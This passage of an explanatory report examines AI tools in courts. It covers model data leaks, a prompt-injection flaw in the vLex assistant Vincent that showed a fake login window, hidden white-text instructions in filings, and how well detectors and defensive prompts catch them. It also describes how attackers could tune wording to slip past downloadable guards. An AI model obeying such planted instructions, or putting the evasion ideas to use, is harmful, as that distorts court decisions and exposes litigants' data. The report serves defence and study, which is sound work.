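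The most worrying result for courts may be that the models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which answers were correct. Six of the set-ups were right in only 18% to 45% of their guesses overall, but in 89% to 97% of those marked as high-confidence. Somebody could therefore run a model over thousands of published rulings and keep only the high-confidence answers, which would be mostly correct. Deuber and colleagues' students had to spend half an hour on each decision, and the need for that effort protects people in whom nobody is especially interested. An automated search would remove that protection. It is uncertain whether models do this as well with rulings as with interviews, because a ruling often contains less about a person's career and more about private events that never reached the web.

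These studies suggest that a modern model with web access poses a serious risk to people in court rulings if they have a public profile or their case reached the news. The risk seems much lower for private individuals in short, well-redacted decisions. Overestimating the risk can also discourage courts from publishing decisions. Over a decade, German courts published only 2.3% of their decisions on official free websites, and Nyffenegger and colleagues suspect that fear of inadequate redaction is part of the reason.

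None of the five results measures the danger to the woman in the protection-order case, because her former partner already knows her name and wants to find out where she lives. In both experiments that report results by type of information, places were easier to recover than people's names. If the published decision mentions her son's school for deaf children, and the region has only two, her former partner could narrow down where she lives without a language model. The court should therefore check the draft against what he already knows as well as what a stranger could find.

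### What a trained model can reveal

A model can also leak data from the documents it trained on. The simplest attack, membership inference, tries to establish whether a particular document was in the training set. Models usually perform a little better on examples they have already seen, so the attacker submits the document and calculates the loss. For a classifier, this can be

loss = −ln(score for the correct label)

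The attacker guesses that the document was in the training set if the loss is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.05, the attacker would guess that the model trained on a letter that scores 0.99 (a loss of 0.01) but not on one that scores 0.80 (a loss of 0.22). This simple method is often wrong, because an easy document can score 0.99 even if it was not in the training set. A more careful attacker compares the result with that of a similar model that did not train on the document.

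The attacker must already have the text, so this attack seldom reveals what a document contains. But membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a court trained a model only on sealed domestic violence cases, a match would show that the person in the letter was involved in such a case. A match could also help someone confirm that a leaked document is genuine. A court can make the attack harder by having the model return only a label, without a score, and by not letting the public query it.

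Memorised text is more dangerous, because the model can supply information that the attacker does not have. Ochs and Habernal describe an experiment by Lukas and colleagues (2023), who trained versions of GPT-2, an early LLM, on European Court of Human Rights cases and then had them fill in masked names from the same cases. The models got up to 18% of the names right, and larger versions generally leaked more.

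Two precautions nearly eliminated the problem. The models recovered none of the personal data when the researchers removed it before training. They recovered fewer than 1% of the names when the researchers trained them on the original text using a form of differential privacy, which adds random noise to each adjustment of the model to limit how much it can learn from any single document. Differential privacy usually makes a model less useful, so a court would normally do better to redact the text before training.

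The first precaution can't be used for redaction models, because they must be trained on text that contains names to learn what to remove. Before Salierno and colleagues taught GiusBERTo to redact, for example, they trained it to fill in missing words in the Court of Auditors' decisions, including unredacted versions. Lukas and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2. Salierno and colleagues illustrate GiusBERTo's guesses with a procedural phrase and report no test with names, so it is unclear whether the model could supply a pensioner's name. A court should run that test before it shares such a model with anyone outside.

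### The flaw in Vincent

An LLM can leak a file it hasn't memorised. If an assistant can read a client's documents, an instruction hidden in one of them may make the assistant reveal material from another or trick the user into giving an attacker access.

In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor described a flaw of this kind in Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers made by the legal research company vLex. If a lawyer uploaded a document from an untrusted source, hidden text in the document could make Vincent include web code in its answer, and the lawyer's browser would then run the code. In the demonstration, the code displayed a fake login window. Any password the lawyer typed there would have gone to the attacker, who could then have tried to open the lawyer's case files.

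The weakness was partly in ordinary web software, because Vincent's page ran the model's answer as code instead of displaying it as plain text. Developers have known for decades how to prevent this, and the fix works even if the model follows the hidden instruction. Filters on a model's output can catch some other leaks, but an answer that mentions a client's diagnosis may look the same whether the lawyer or an attacker asked for it.

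PromptArmor showed that an attacker could have stolen a password, but not that anyone had done so or that any client's data had left the system. Most of the experiments on models also show possible leaks rather than actual breaches. Lukas and colleagues, for example, extracted names from their own GPT-2 models, not from a court's. But a lack of known breaches is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed one. A law firm that keeps no record of what its assistant read, displayed and sent could not tell whether a flaw had exposed a client's file.

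## Detecting manipulated documents

A court can screen a filing for manipulation before its classifiers or summarisers process the text. Almost all available detectors look for prompt injection, so they would not catch evasion. Even for prompt injection, most detectors that researchers have tested on legal documents either miss the attack or flag many unmanipulated documents.

### What each kind of detector can find

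The simplest detector searches the extracted text for a list of phrases that attackers often use and flags any match. It costs almost nothing, runs on the court's own computers and shows a clerk exactly which words were flagged. It misses any wording that isn't on the list, including the same instruction in another language. It would also flag a judgment that quotes a hidden instruction to penalize its use, because a phrase search can't establish whether a person could see the words.

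A second method compares the text in the file with the text on the visible page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that searches the extracted text for suspicious phrases. For each match, it makes an image of that part of the page, runs OCR on the image and compares the output with the extracted text. Words that are in the file but not in the image are hidden, however they were hidden.

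Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference. It raised three false alarms (0.092%), two because the OCR failed on non-English letters and one because of very small print. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 web documents that contained one, mostly CVs and academic papers, and did not flag six documents with visible prompts. The perfect score overstates the tool's accuracy, because Murray had collected many of the documents by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's own list.

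The comparison also does not detect instructions in ordinary black type. It might miss the hidden arguments that Macia found in the first Supreme Court case, because the tool checks only passages that already look suspicious. Comparing every page in full would catch such arguments but would also report every harmless hidden word.

Most guards are small trained classifiers, which can catch wording that no list contains. But they normally receive only extracted text, as did the guard that missed three-quarters of the hidden instructions in Thienpreecha and Subramanian's test. Their performance also depends on their training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors, mostly on records that AI agents receive from other software. One of them, PIGuard, found 95% of the planted instructions in one benchmark and 2% in another when its threshold was set to allow 1%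 false positives. Its developers had trained it on more than 1,000 examples from the first benchmark. At its normal threshold, it flagged a message confirming a password change.

The most flexible detector is an LLM given a description of what counts as manipulation and a passage to assess. It can catch an instruction that contains no stock phrase, because it can consider the action being requested. But it costs more than a guard, and the passage may contain an instruction aimed at the detector.

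### Eleven guards and 1,193 contracts

In November 2026, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob published the first false positive rates for guards on legal contracts, in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. All three work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company. They tested eleven publicly downloadable guards on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. They split each contract into chunks, usually of 512 tokens, and counted the contract as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5.

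To measure detection, the researchers inserted statements into 60 contracts from each collection. Nine of the statements were instructions to an AI reviewer, such as to report that the contract promised no particular level of service. Some were blunt orders, while others were worded like contract clauses. Two harmless statements served as controls: an ordinary clause about sending notices, and a request that AI reviewers include the contract's date in any summary.

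Some contracts score high whatever anyone adds to them, so the researchers compared each altered contract with its own original. They call the result paired AUC:

paired AUC = (pairs where the altered contract scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. The last column of the table gives the AUC for the harmless statements. If that figure is also high, the guard is partly reacting to the insertion of a clause. Both AUC columns are for the public contracts.

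| Detector | False positives, private | False positives, public | Paired AUC, attacks | Paired AUC, harmless statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.888 | 0.729 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.795 | 0.546 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.656 | 0.525 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.652 | 0.475 |
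| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.646 | 0.567 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100% | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 0.563 | 0.463 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.519 | 0.500 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.506 | 0.479 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 0% | 0% | 0.493 | 0.504 |
| Five search patterns | 0.29% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.692 |

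Four guards flagged between 43% and 100% of the harmless contracts, so a court using one of them would learn almost nothing from an alarm. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but it also flagged none of the attacks, even when the researchers gave it each one alone, and its paired AUC is no better than guessing.

Horizon Labs' guard had the highest paired AUC of the eleven, but it often reacted to the harmless statements too. It was also the best on both sets of agent records in Liu's test, where it flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless records. But on the private contracts it flagged 15%, so a supplier's figures for other kinds of text are a poor guide for a court.

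The researchers wrote the five search patterns before scoring any contract. The patterns flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones. They matched only two of the nine attacks, but no guard was clearly better, because the guards that found more attacks also raised more false alarms.

### Using one LLM to check another

The two Claude models did much better than the guards. Opus 4.8 gave every altered contract a higher score than its original and did not flag the harmless request about the contract's date. Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and cheaper, came close, but it flagged that request in at least 80% of the contracts.

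The researchers also combined the models. Haiku screened everything, and Opus checked only what Haiku flagged. On the private contracts, the combination found 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of Opus alone. The pair also stopped flagging the harmless request. But Opus never receives an attack that Haiku misses, so an attacker only needs to evade the cheaper model.

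Opus's false positive rates of zero are less certain than they look. Heimann and colleagues present the false positive rates as covering every contract, but Haiku's 1.67% and 5% are exactly one and three contracts out of 60, and match no whole number of contracts out of the full 683 or 510. If Opus's rates also come from 60 contracts in each collection, its true rate on either could be as high as 5%.

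Ivo AI may also benefit from a finding that favours LLMs, and its researchers wrote both the attacks and the LLMs' instructions. However, anyone can repeat the guard tests on the public contracts. Most guards also did about as well on new attacks that another company's LLM wrote without access to the original ones. The study covers only English-language US contracts, not court filings, and does not test text hidden by formatting.

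### Why legal documents confuse guards

Contracts are full of commands, and guards designed for chat messages could misclassify a clause about what a supplier "shall" do as an order to the model. To test this, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences and varied one feature at a time. Replacing "must" with "shall" made little difference to most guards. A standard legal opening had a large effect only on ProtectAI v2. The best-known attack phrase, an order to ignore earlier instructions, sharply raised the scores of all eight guards whose scores could still rise. Addressing the sentence to an AI system, which ought to be suspicious in a contract, lowered the scores of seven of the eleven guards.

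So most of the guards detect the style of familiar attacks better than they detect what a sentence would make an AI do. Legal commands only partly explain the false alarms. For example, deepset and DistilBERT flagged nearly any contract passage once it reached about 20 tokens.

Long documents also give a guard more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a document with n chunks is

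1 − 0.99^n

This gives 12% for a contract of 13 chunks, the median in both collections, and 78% for the longest public contract, which has 152.

Length can also hide a real attack, because one sentence is a small part of a 512-token chunk. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four bluntest attacks when tested on them alone, but only 2% of the contracts into which the researchers had inserted them. Smaller chunks might reduce this dilution, but they would also create more chances for a false alarm. They would do little against the five attacks written as contract clauses, because no guard that left most ordinary contracts unflagged detected more than two of these, even without surrounding text.

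A court also can't solve the problem by choosing the guard that scores best on one legal test, because a guard's score can change with the subject of the planted text. ProtectAI v2's paired AUC on the private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765 when the planted text concerned confidentiality instead of service levels.

### False claims that a question is settled

Three other planted statements claimed, without giving any instruction, that lawyers for both sides had already approved the relevant terms, or that the terms were in a separate letter and outside the scope of any review. None of the guards could distinguish these unauthorised claims from ordinary contract text. The LLMs caught some of them, and Haiku caught more than Opus.

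In the protection-order case, the former partner could claim in the reply that both sides had agreed to leave the hospital letter out of the hearing. As with a false alibi on a seized phone, nobody could tell from the wording whether this was true, so someone would have to check whether the agreement existed.

### 167 innocent filers for each attacker

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one filing in 10,000 contains an attack. This figure is invented, because the 40 filings that Bonin reports don't give a reliable rate. Suppose also that the detector has Haiku's lower false positive rate of 1.67% and catches every attack:

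9,999 harmless filings × 1.67% = 167 false alarms

1 manipulated filing × 100% = 1 true alarm

The court would flag 167 innocent filers for each attacker, so a flagged filing would have only a 0.6% chance of containing an attack. If the detector caught 90% of attacks, the court would flag 186 innocent filers for each attacker caught.

A lower false positive rate helps only if the detector also finds enough attacks. The five search patterns would raise 29 false alarms in 10,000 filings but catch only about two attacks in nine, so the court would still flag about 130 innocent filers for each attacker it caught. With Murray's false positive rate of 0.092%, it would flag about nine innocent filers per attacker, provided the tool found every attack and performed as well on court filings as on academic papers.

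For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a court would need to test the detector on about 30,000 harmless filings with no false alarms. Murray's test, the much larger of the two tests, used about a ninth as many.

A court could get better results by checking only filings it already has reason to suspect. If one in 100 of those contained an attack, a detector with a 1.67% false positive rate would flag fewer than two innocent filings for each attack.

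### The cost of accusations and outside checks

If an alarm only makes a clerk look at a passage, a mistake wastes a few minutes, but an accusation can do a lawyer much more harm. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports that in June 2026 the bar association of the Brazilian state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for alleged prompt injection, before it had received formal notice from the court. The suspension followed a judge's published decision, not an automatic alert, but it shows that an accusation can have severe consequences before an investigation ends.

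False alarms would also affect some people more than others. Heimann and colleagues warn that parties with longer or more heavily formatted contracts may get worse service, and two of Murray's three false alarms involved non-English letters. A court could therefore flag some people's documents more often because of how their names are spelled. Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard alert a human lawyer instead of blocking a document, though they acknowledge that people stop paying attention when too many alerts are false.

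Screening also creates a privacy risk, because the detector has to process every document in full, including the woman's hospital letter. The eleven guards can run on a laptop, so a court could keep its files in-house. Heimann and colleagues used the Claude models through an online service. A court that did the same would send all its filings, including sealed ones, to an outside company, even if only one in 10,000 had been manipulated.

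A court could run an open LLM on its own machines instead. Liu tried two small models, which caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in agent records at a false positive rate of 1%. Both date from 2024, so newer models may do better. The court could also screen everything in-house and send only the flagged passages to a stronger outside model. This would expose far less personal data, but a flagged passage could still describe the woman's depression.

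### Innocent reasons for hidden text

CIJMG describes prompt injection as intentional fraud. That description fits an instruction that somebody planted to steer an AI, but a detector finds only the hidden text, which may have got there in other ways.

Scanned documents are the most common example of invisible text that differs from the visible page. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognised text so that people can search the document, and this layer can contain recognition errors. Heimann and colleagues found words broken up by stray spaces in 90% of 120 private contracts and all of 120 public ones. When a search finds words that don't appear on the visible page, Schlegel rightly asks whether the cause is a glitch, a recognition error or something hidden.

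Hidden text can also be left over from a template or a shared draft. One attack in the contract study imitated a leftover drafting note, and the researchers point out that a genuine note like this could appear without an attacker. Pontes reports that the lawyer in the second Supreme Court case said he had only filed a document that another lawyer had prepared.

Some hidden text is there to make a document accessible. For example, an author can attach a hidden description to a photograph so that screen-reading software can read it aloud to a blind person. Attackers can put instructions in these descriptions, but a detector that flagged every hidden description would penalise filers who make their documents accessible.

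Even a hidden instruction to an AI may have nothing to do with the court. Murray found many CVs with hidden text instructing recruitment software to recommend the candidate. If an employer filed one of these CVs as evidence in a discrimination case, the court's detector might flag the employer for something the applicant did. Murray also found a research paper with a hidden request for AI reviewers to use a certain phrase. Its authors wanted to identify reviewers who had relied on AI, not to get a better review.

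A hidden instruction to an AI is strong evidence that somebody wanted to influence it, but weaker evidence of who did it and why. Hidden text that repeats the page or describes a picture is not evidence of manipulation. To tell these cases apart, a court needs the original file, any record of who edited it and an explanation from the filer. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, writing in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), point out that Brazil has no set procedure for revealing and preserving hidden text, having an expert examine it or letting the accused challenge the technical findings, so each judge has to improvise.

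### Attackers who know the detector

The researchers tested fixed attacks, which no one revised after seeing a detector's output, so Liu describes the detection rates in that study as upper bounds. This limitation doesn't affect the false positive rates, which depend only on harmless documents.

Phrase lists would be the easiest to evade, because an attacker who knows the list can use other words. Guards that anyone can download are almost as easy to prepare for, because a lawyer could run one and keep rewriting an instruction until its score fell below the threshold. LLM detectors are harder to predict, particularly if the court keeps its instructions secret, but an attacker could practise on the same commercial model. Neither Liu nor Heimann and colleagues report testing their LLM detectors against an attacker who had practised this way.

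Comparing hidden with visible text may be harder to evade, because rewording an instruction doesn't make it visible. An attacker could try to find a shade of text that OCR can read but people can't see. To counter this, Murray made the tool blur low-contrast areas before running OCR. If the comparison works, the attacker has to put the instruction where a clerk or the other side can read it. An LLM could still follow the instruction, but the attempt would be much riskier.

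An attacker could also use the detector against someone else. For example, the former partner could send the woman a threatening letter as a PDF with a hidden instruction. If she attaches the letter to her request as evidence, the detector flags her filing.

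## Secure document handling and human review

A detector protects a court only from the attacks it recognises. A court can also design its software to limit the damage from undetected attacks, for instance by never passing hidden text to the summariser. CNJ described a detailed design of this kind in the technical note that its council approved unanimously on 9 June 2026.

The note is part of Proseg-IA, a CNJ programme to protect the courts' AI systems from manipulation. Plans for the programme also include a national survey of weak points, an audit method, security requirements for suppliers and a procedure for responding to incidents. The note is advisory. CNJ sent it to the courts for their information and "eventuais providências", roughly "any steps that may be needed".

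### The path of a PDF through the court's software

In the protection-order case, the former partner's reply contains an instruction in white text for any AI to leave out the hospital letter, and extraction makes it look like normal text. CNJ recommends that the software record each passage's document, page, font size, colour, contrast, position, layer and opacity. The software would then mark the instruction as white text on a white page. CNJ would prefer a separate system to do this, so that the AI tool never opens the raw file.

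The software next separates the text a person would normally see from anything suspicious, such as tiny print, hidden layers, comments or unusual metadata. The summariser works from the visible text. Because the separation depends on appearance, not wording, it should also keep out hidden arguments like those in the first Supreme Court case.

Setting aside all invisible text can hurt honest filers, though. If the hospital letter is a scan, the only text in the file may be an invisible layer that the scanning software added. The summary would then omit the whole letter, which is what the former partner wanted. The court can avoid this by running its own OCR on the page image and treating the result as the visible text.

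*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists a related threat, "input silencing", in which filtering removes something from a document that the model should have considered. The design is for grant applications, but courts could copy one of its precautions. The software calculates a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) for the original document and another for the cleaned text, and it reports any suspicious content it found. An auditor can then check which version the model received. The hashes do not show that the cleaning was correct, so somebody still has to compare the two texts.

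CNJ also warns courts not to discard suspicious text silently. The software should keep the passage, record why it set the passage aside and let a person review it. CIJMG, the Minas Gerais advisory centre, instead suggests filters that remove metadata and hidden text. Removal protects the model equally well, but unless the filter also raises an alert, nobody has a reason to check the original file for what a lawyer hid.

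The visible text can also contain instructions, so CNJ recommends wrapping everything from the case file in a label that identifies it as untrusted data. The model can still ignore this label, just as it can ignore the special tokens around the court's own instructions.

The model's answer should follow a fixed format. A summary should have separate fields for the main facts, requests, legal grounds, relevant documents, disputed points and uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each. A classifier should give its suggested label, its confidence, the evidence it used and the alternatives. These formats leave less room for a conclusion planted in a document, and a clerk can check each statement against the cited page.

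Page references are much less useful when a summary omits a document, because there is no reference to check. A court could add a simple program that lists every document in the file and marks those the summary does not cite. The judge would then see that the summary left out the hospital letter. The program only compares document numbers, so an instruction in the reply could not make it skip one.

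An output filter checks the answer against fixed rules before anyone receives it. The software also logs the input, the passages used, the answer, the versions of the model and its instructions, the filters triggered and the user's name. If someone later suspects manipulation, the court can process the same file again and compare the results. Because the log would contain copies of the hospital letter and other sensitive text, the court has to protect it as carefully as the case file.

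CNJ recommends adding a note to the case record if the software finds a hidden instruction. The note could state which document contained the text, how the author hid it, what the software did with it and when. It records only the finding, and the judge decides on any penalty. Both sides can then respond. If the woman had attached a threatening letter in which her former partner had hidden an instruction, she could explain where the letter came from.

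### Leaks and hijacked behaviour

CNJ distinguishes two kinds of damage. In a leak, the model reveals something it should not, such as a password, sealed information or part of the court's instructions. In hijacked behaviour, a document manipulates the model into doing its task wrongly, for example by favouring one side, changing a case's priority or leaving out an argument.

An output filter works best against leaks because the court can often specify in advance what must not appear. For example, the court knows the woman's address, so ordinary software can search every answer for it. But if the summariser omits the hospital letter, the filter has no forbidden words to find. CNJ acknowledges that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has distorted it.

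Filters also miss some leaks. A model could describe the woman's home as the house opposite the school for deaf children, and a search for the street name would find nothing. A stricter filter would block the diagnosis, which the judge may need. The court therefore needs separate rules for the judge's summary and for documents the parties receive.

For tools that only summarise or sort, CNJ suggests another filter that would block or flag wording that belongs in a judgment, such as "I convict" or "I grant the request". This could catch a crude attempt to make a summariser decide the case. It could also flag an accurate summary that quotes an earlier ruling, so alerting a person to check the text seems better than blocking it automatically.

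### Three levels of maturity

CNJ divides its measures into three levels so that courts can introduce them gradually.

| Level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Initial | A record of the tool's purpose and data sources, human supervision, logs, rules for confidential data, basic output controls |
| Recommended | Secure extraction, separation of suspicious text, labels for untrusted data, structured answers linked to evidence |
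| Advanced | Simulated attacks, tests that adapt to the defences, extra detection of suspicious meaning, checks of search collections, regular security audits |

The order is convenient for administrators but leaves a serious gap. A court that has completed only the initial level would have a log of the attack and a person responsible for noticing it, but it can still pass white text unfiltered to its summariser. For tools that read litigants' PDFs, secure extraction should come first.

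CNJ favors gradual change because doing everything at once could strain budgets and lead courts to comply only on paper. It wants to focus first on LLM tools that process outside documents. It also proposes recording each tool's exposure to attack in Sinapses, the national platform where courts register their AI systems. The entries would show, for instance, whether a tool uses OCR, handles sealed data or has undergone adversarial tests. This is a large task because CNJ had already counted 157 projects.

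Some courts acted before the national note. Rondônia's state court (TJRO) issued its own advice, *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário*, in November 2025. CNJ's decision approving the national note cites the regional labour court's account of the Parauapebas case. The court reported that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious text while the judge checked it. If that account is right, at least one widely used tool already blocked suspicious text for review in May 2026.

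New protections for the AI tools of Paraíba's state court took effect on 21 July, PB Agora reported. The CNJ devoted November to a campaign on cybersecurity in the courts, according to Justiça em Foco's *CNJ lança mês de conscientização em segurança cibernética no Judiciário* (2026). There appears to be no public count of how many courts have reached each level, so it is hard to judge how much of the design is in use.

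Secure extraction protects only the documents that pass through it. A judge who uploads a petition to a personal chatbot account bypasses the court's protections. Justen (2026), a law firm's summary of a research report on Brazilian courts, describes the use of court-supplied generative tools as very limited.

### Defensive prompts in Minas Gerais and Acre

Defensive prompts are meant to guard against instructions planted in case documents. The user gives them to the model before the documents, and they require no new software. Under CIJMG's May 2026 version, the model should ignore any command from the parties and obey only the user. If it finds a planted instruction, it should display a warning with the instruction's location and full text, and state whether it obeyed.

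The warning is useful, although a model that has followed a hidden instruction may not report it. The rest of CIJMG's prompt is much harder to defend. It instructs the model to print the full name and CPF (Brazil's individual taxpayer number) of the party and the lawyer, then draft a section that fines the party the maximum amount and refers the matter to the bar association and prosecutors.

This contradicts CIJMG's own advice. The same note forbids users from letting an AI assess facts, weigh evidence or decide the merits of a case. It also explains that a judge must warn the party before imposing this fine, and suggests first asking whether the petition contains a hidden prompt. The penalty is drafted as if the answer were yes, and the judge would start from that draft.

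A court using this prompt could also punish the wrong person. The prompt applies the fine to the party, even though the lawyer in the first Supreme Court case said his client knew nothing about the hidden text. In a case like the woman's, if she attached the threatening letter with its hidden instruction, a Brazilian court's draft could include her name and CPF and the maximum fine against her for an instruction her former partner had hidden.

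Reviewers don't need a CPF to check a suspicious passage. Printing it in the warning creates another copy of personal data, which could end up in a published decision if the judge reuses the draft. CNJ's output filters might also block the warning, since they screen for personal identifiers, among other things. Courts would do better to keep the warning and the document number, and leave out the CPF and the penalty. They should also link to the preserved passage instead of copying it, because a copied instruction could affect the next AI tool that processes the draft.

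The state courts of Acre adopted CIJMG's note in July 2026, along with a security protocol from the federal appeals court for Brazil's fifth region. *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026), by Acre's advisory centre, CIJAC, reproduces both. The protocol is a long defensive prompt with 11 rules, which the user pastes in at the start of a session or saves as a permanent instruction. Its rules on penalties and personal data are more cautious.

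| | Minas Gerais prompt | Protocol adopted in Acre |
|---|---|---|
| Identity numbers | Prints the CPF in full | Avoids repeating them, and masks them if they must appear |
| Serious attempt | Shows a warning and then the draft | Withholds the draft until the user confirms |
| Penalty | Drafts the maximum fine | Drafts none |
| Doubt about what the user wants | No specific rule | Asks the user |

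CIJAC endorsed all the recommendations in both documents, so judges in Acre now have official advice both to print identity numbers and to mask them.

The protocol still works only if the model follows it. According to CIJAC's own text, its effectiveness varies between models. The published text includes the phrases that should raise an alarm, so an attacker can avoid them. It also includes the sentence that switches the protocol off. The model should accept this sentence only from the user, but it cannot reliably identify who wrote the sentence.

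In the option that the protocol describes as safest, the user pastes the text of each document between markers that show who filed it. The markers help the model identify the parties, but pasting removes the formatting that would show that a passage was hidden.

There is some evidence that defensive prompts help. In Guo and colleagues' small test, one extra sentence made two models ignore wrong instructions about a sum. But a law firm's paper, Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026), cites a review of 128 studies that found defences of varying effectiveness and no definitive solution. A defensive prompt is worth using because it takes almost no effort to add, but a court should not treat it as a substitute for secure extraction.

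CIJMG also suggests using auditing models to check the first model's answers for manipulation, bias or invented content. This is better than the protocol's method of having a model reread its own answer, because a model that has accepted a planted instruction may accept it again. But an auditing model that receives the same PDF also receives the sentence hidden in white text, so it should work from the visible text and look for anything important that the summary leaves out. The court would have to pay for a second model to process each file, and if an outside company ran that model, the company would also receive the woman's documents.

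### The argument that a judge decides anyway

CIJMG makes a strong claim for human review. It argues that if a judge's staff read the AI's text critically and validate all of it, they neutralise any injection that has passed the technical filters. In other words, manipulation can do no harm as long as a person makes the decision. This follows only if four things are true:

1. The reviewer sees the original documents.
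2. The reviewer has time to read them.
3. The reviewer would notice if the AI had left something out.
4. A person reviews every label, including those that put a case at the back of the queue.

Courts can usually meet the condition about originals, since the reviewer can easily open the PDF. But the page with white text looks normal, so the reviewer has no particular reason to compare it with the summary. A reviewer who uses a search tool sees the originals of only the documents it finds.

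Time is a bigger problem. The Superior Court of Justice received about 15,400 cases per judge in 2025, or roughly 70 each working day. Staff share this work, but even a large team cannot study every page. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who took a post in a civil court only because he was willing to use AI. He called the workload there "absurd". A summary saves time because the judge does not read the whole file, so a judge who checks it against every page saves little or no time.

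In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people notice events that an automated aid misses. They asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some with an aid that usually warned them of events but missed some. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the missed events, while those without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. The students with the aid could still see the instruments, just as a judge who uses a classifier can still open the file.

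The experiment tested students watching dials, and trained lawyers may be more suspicious when reading a summary. No comparable experiment with judges and manipulated summaries seems to exist. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that access to the original is enough. CNJ similarly warns in its note that human review can become "merely formal" in busy courts unless reviewers have logs, sources and marked passages.

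The condition about labels is the easiest to disprove, because triage exists so that people do not have to look at every case at once. In the invented example with 1,000 requests and a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags 60 requests and leaves 940 in the ordinary queue, including ten urgent ones. The duty judge reads the 60 the same day and can correct the 20 false alarms, but nobody reads the other 940 for about two weeks. If a clerk read a random 5% of them each day, the chance of finding at least one of the ten urgent requests would be about 40%.

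Human review is fairly good at stopping a litigant who pushes a routine request to the front, but poor at finding an urgent request that a backdoor or a dishonest insider has held back. Review of confidentiality labels has a similar weakness, because it comes too late if a former partner has already opened the address page.

### What defenders of human review can answer

Defenders can reply that careful judges do check. Corcioli told Galf that he does not delegate blindly and has always insisted that his team check everything. According to Justen's summary, users who know the limits of generative AI seem more likely to review its output, which should reduce over-reliance. Both points are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch.

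They can also object that the comparison is unfair, because a judge without AI would have just as many cases, would skim many files and would sometimes overlook a hospital letter. A summary that nobody has manipulated could well reduce such mistakes on average. However, a tool that makes fewer mistakes overall can still make a particular mistake easier to cause, because a litigant can try to choose what a summariser omits but has no such control over which page a tired judge skips.

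Courts hear both sides, so the woman's lawyer will mention the hospital letter at the hearing even if the summary omits it. This protects people who have a lawyer and a hearing. It helps much less if the judge decides from written documents alone, because the same summariser may also condense the lawyer's written arguments.

The parties may not know to ask about a summary. Only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to CNJ data reported on 2 December in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges under which disclosure in the text of a decision is optional. Courts must record the use internally, but that record does not alert the woman's lawyer.

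The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales also relies heavily on the individual judge. It warns of "white text" and stresses that judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. The warning is valuable because a judge who has never heard of hidden text will not look for it. But reading the page more carefully will not reveal white text. Sagin's test with a plain text editor would reveal much of it, though not instructions hidden in metadata.

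Human review works best as the last check on a decision after both sides have argued the case. Triage, confidentiality labels and urgent orders need safeguards that work before a person becomes involved.

### Limits on access and data

One such safeguard is to restrict what each tool can open. The summariser does not need the page with the woman's address. If it has no access to that page, no instruction in the former partner's reply can make it reveal the address. This is more reliable than an output filter, because the model cannot rephrase something it never received. However, somebody has to set permissions for each task and keep them correct as new documents arrive. A tool that cannot open the page also cannot detect that it contradicts another document.

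Data minimisation applies the same idea within a document. The court can replace names, addresses and identity numbers with neutral placeholders before the text reaches the model. Redaction software will miss some of these details, and it may confuse two people with the same surname. Minimisation has little effect on hijacked behaviour. The judge needs the fracture in the summary, so the court cannot remove it, and an instruction telling the model to omit it works just as well without the woman's name.

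Local hosting keeps files away from outside AI companies. Specialists discussed it for Brazilian courts in October 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *“Guerra de tokens” acende alerta sobre dados no Judiciário* (2026). A court that runs its own model has to buy the machines, employ people to maintain them and install security updates itself. It can use only models that it can legally download or build. Local hosting also does not stop prompt injection, since an instruction hidden in white text reaches a local model as easily as a remote one.

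A court that cannot afford its own machines could rent protected ones. Bicakci describes trusted execution environments, in which the processor isolates and encrypts a program's memory so that even the company running the data centre cannot read it. The hardware can also produce a signed record of which model and instructions the court used. The court still has to trust the maker of the processor, and Bicakci adds that the record would not prove that an evaluation was fair or correct.

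### Testing again after every change

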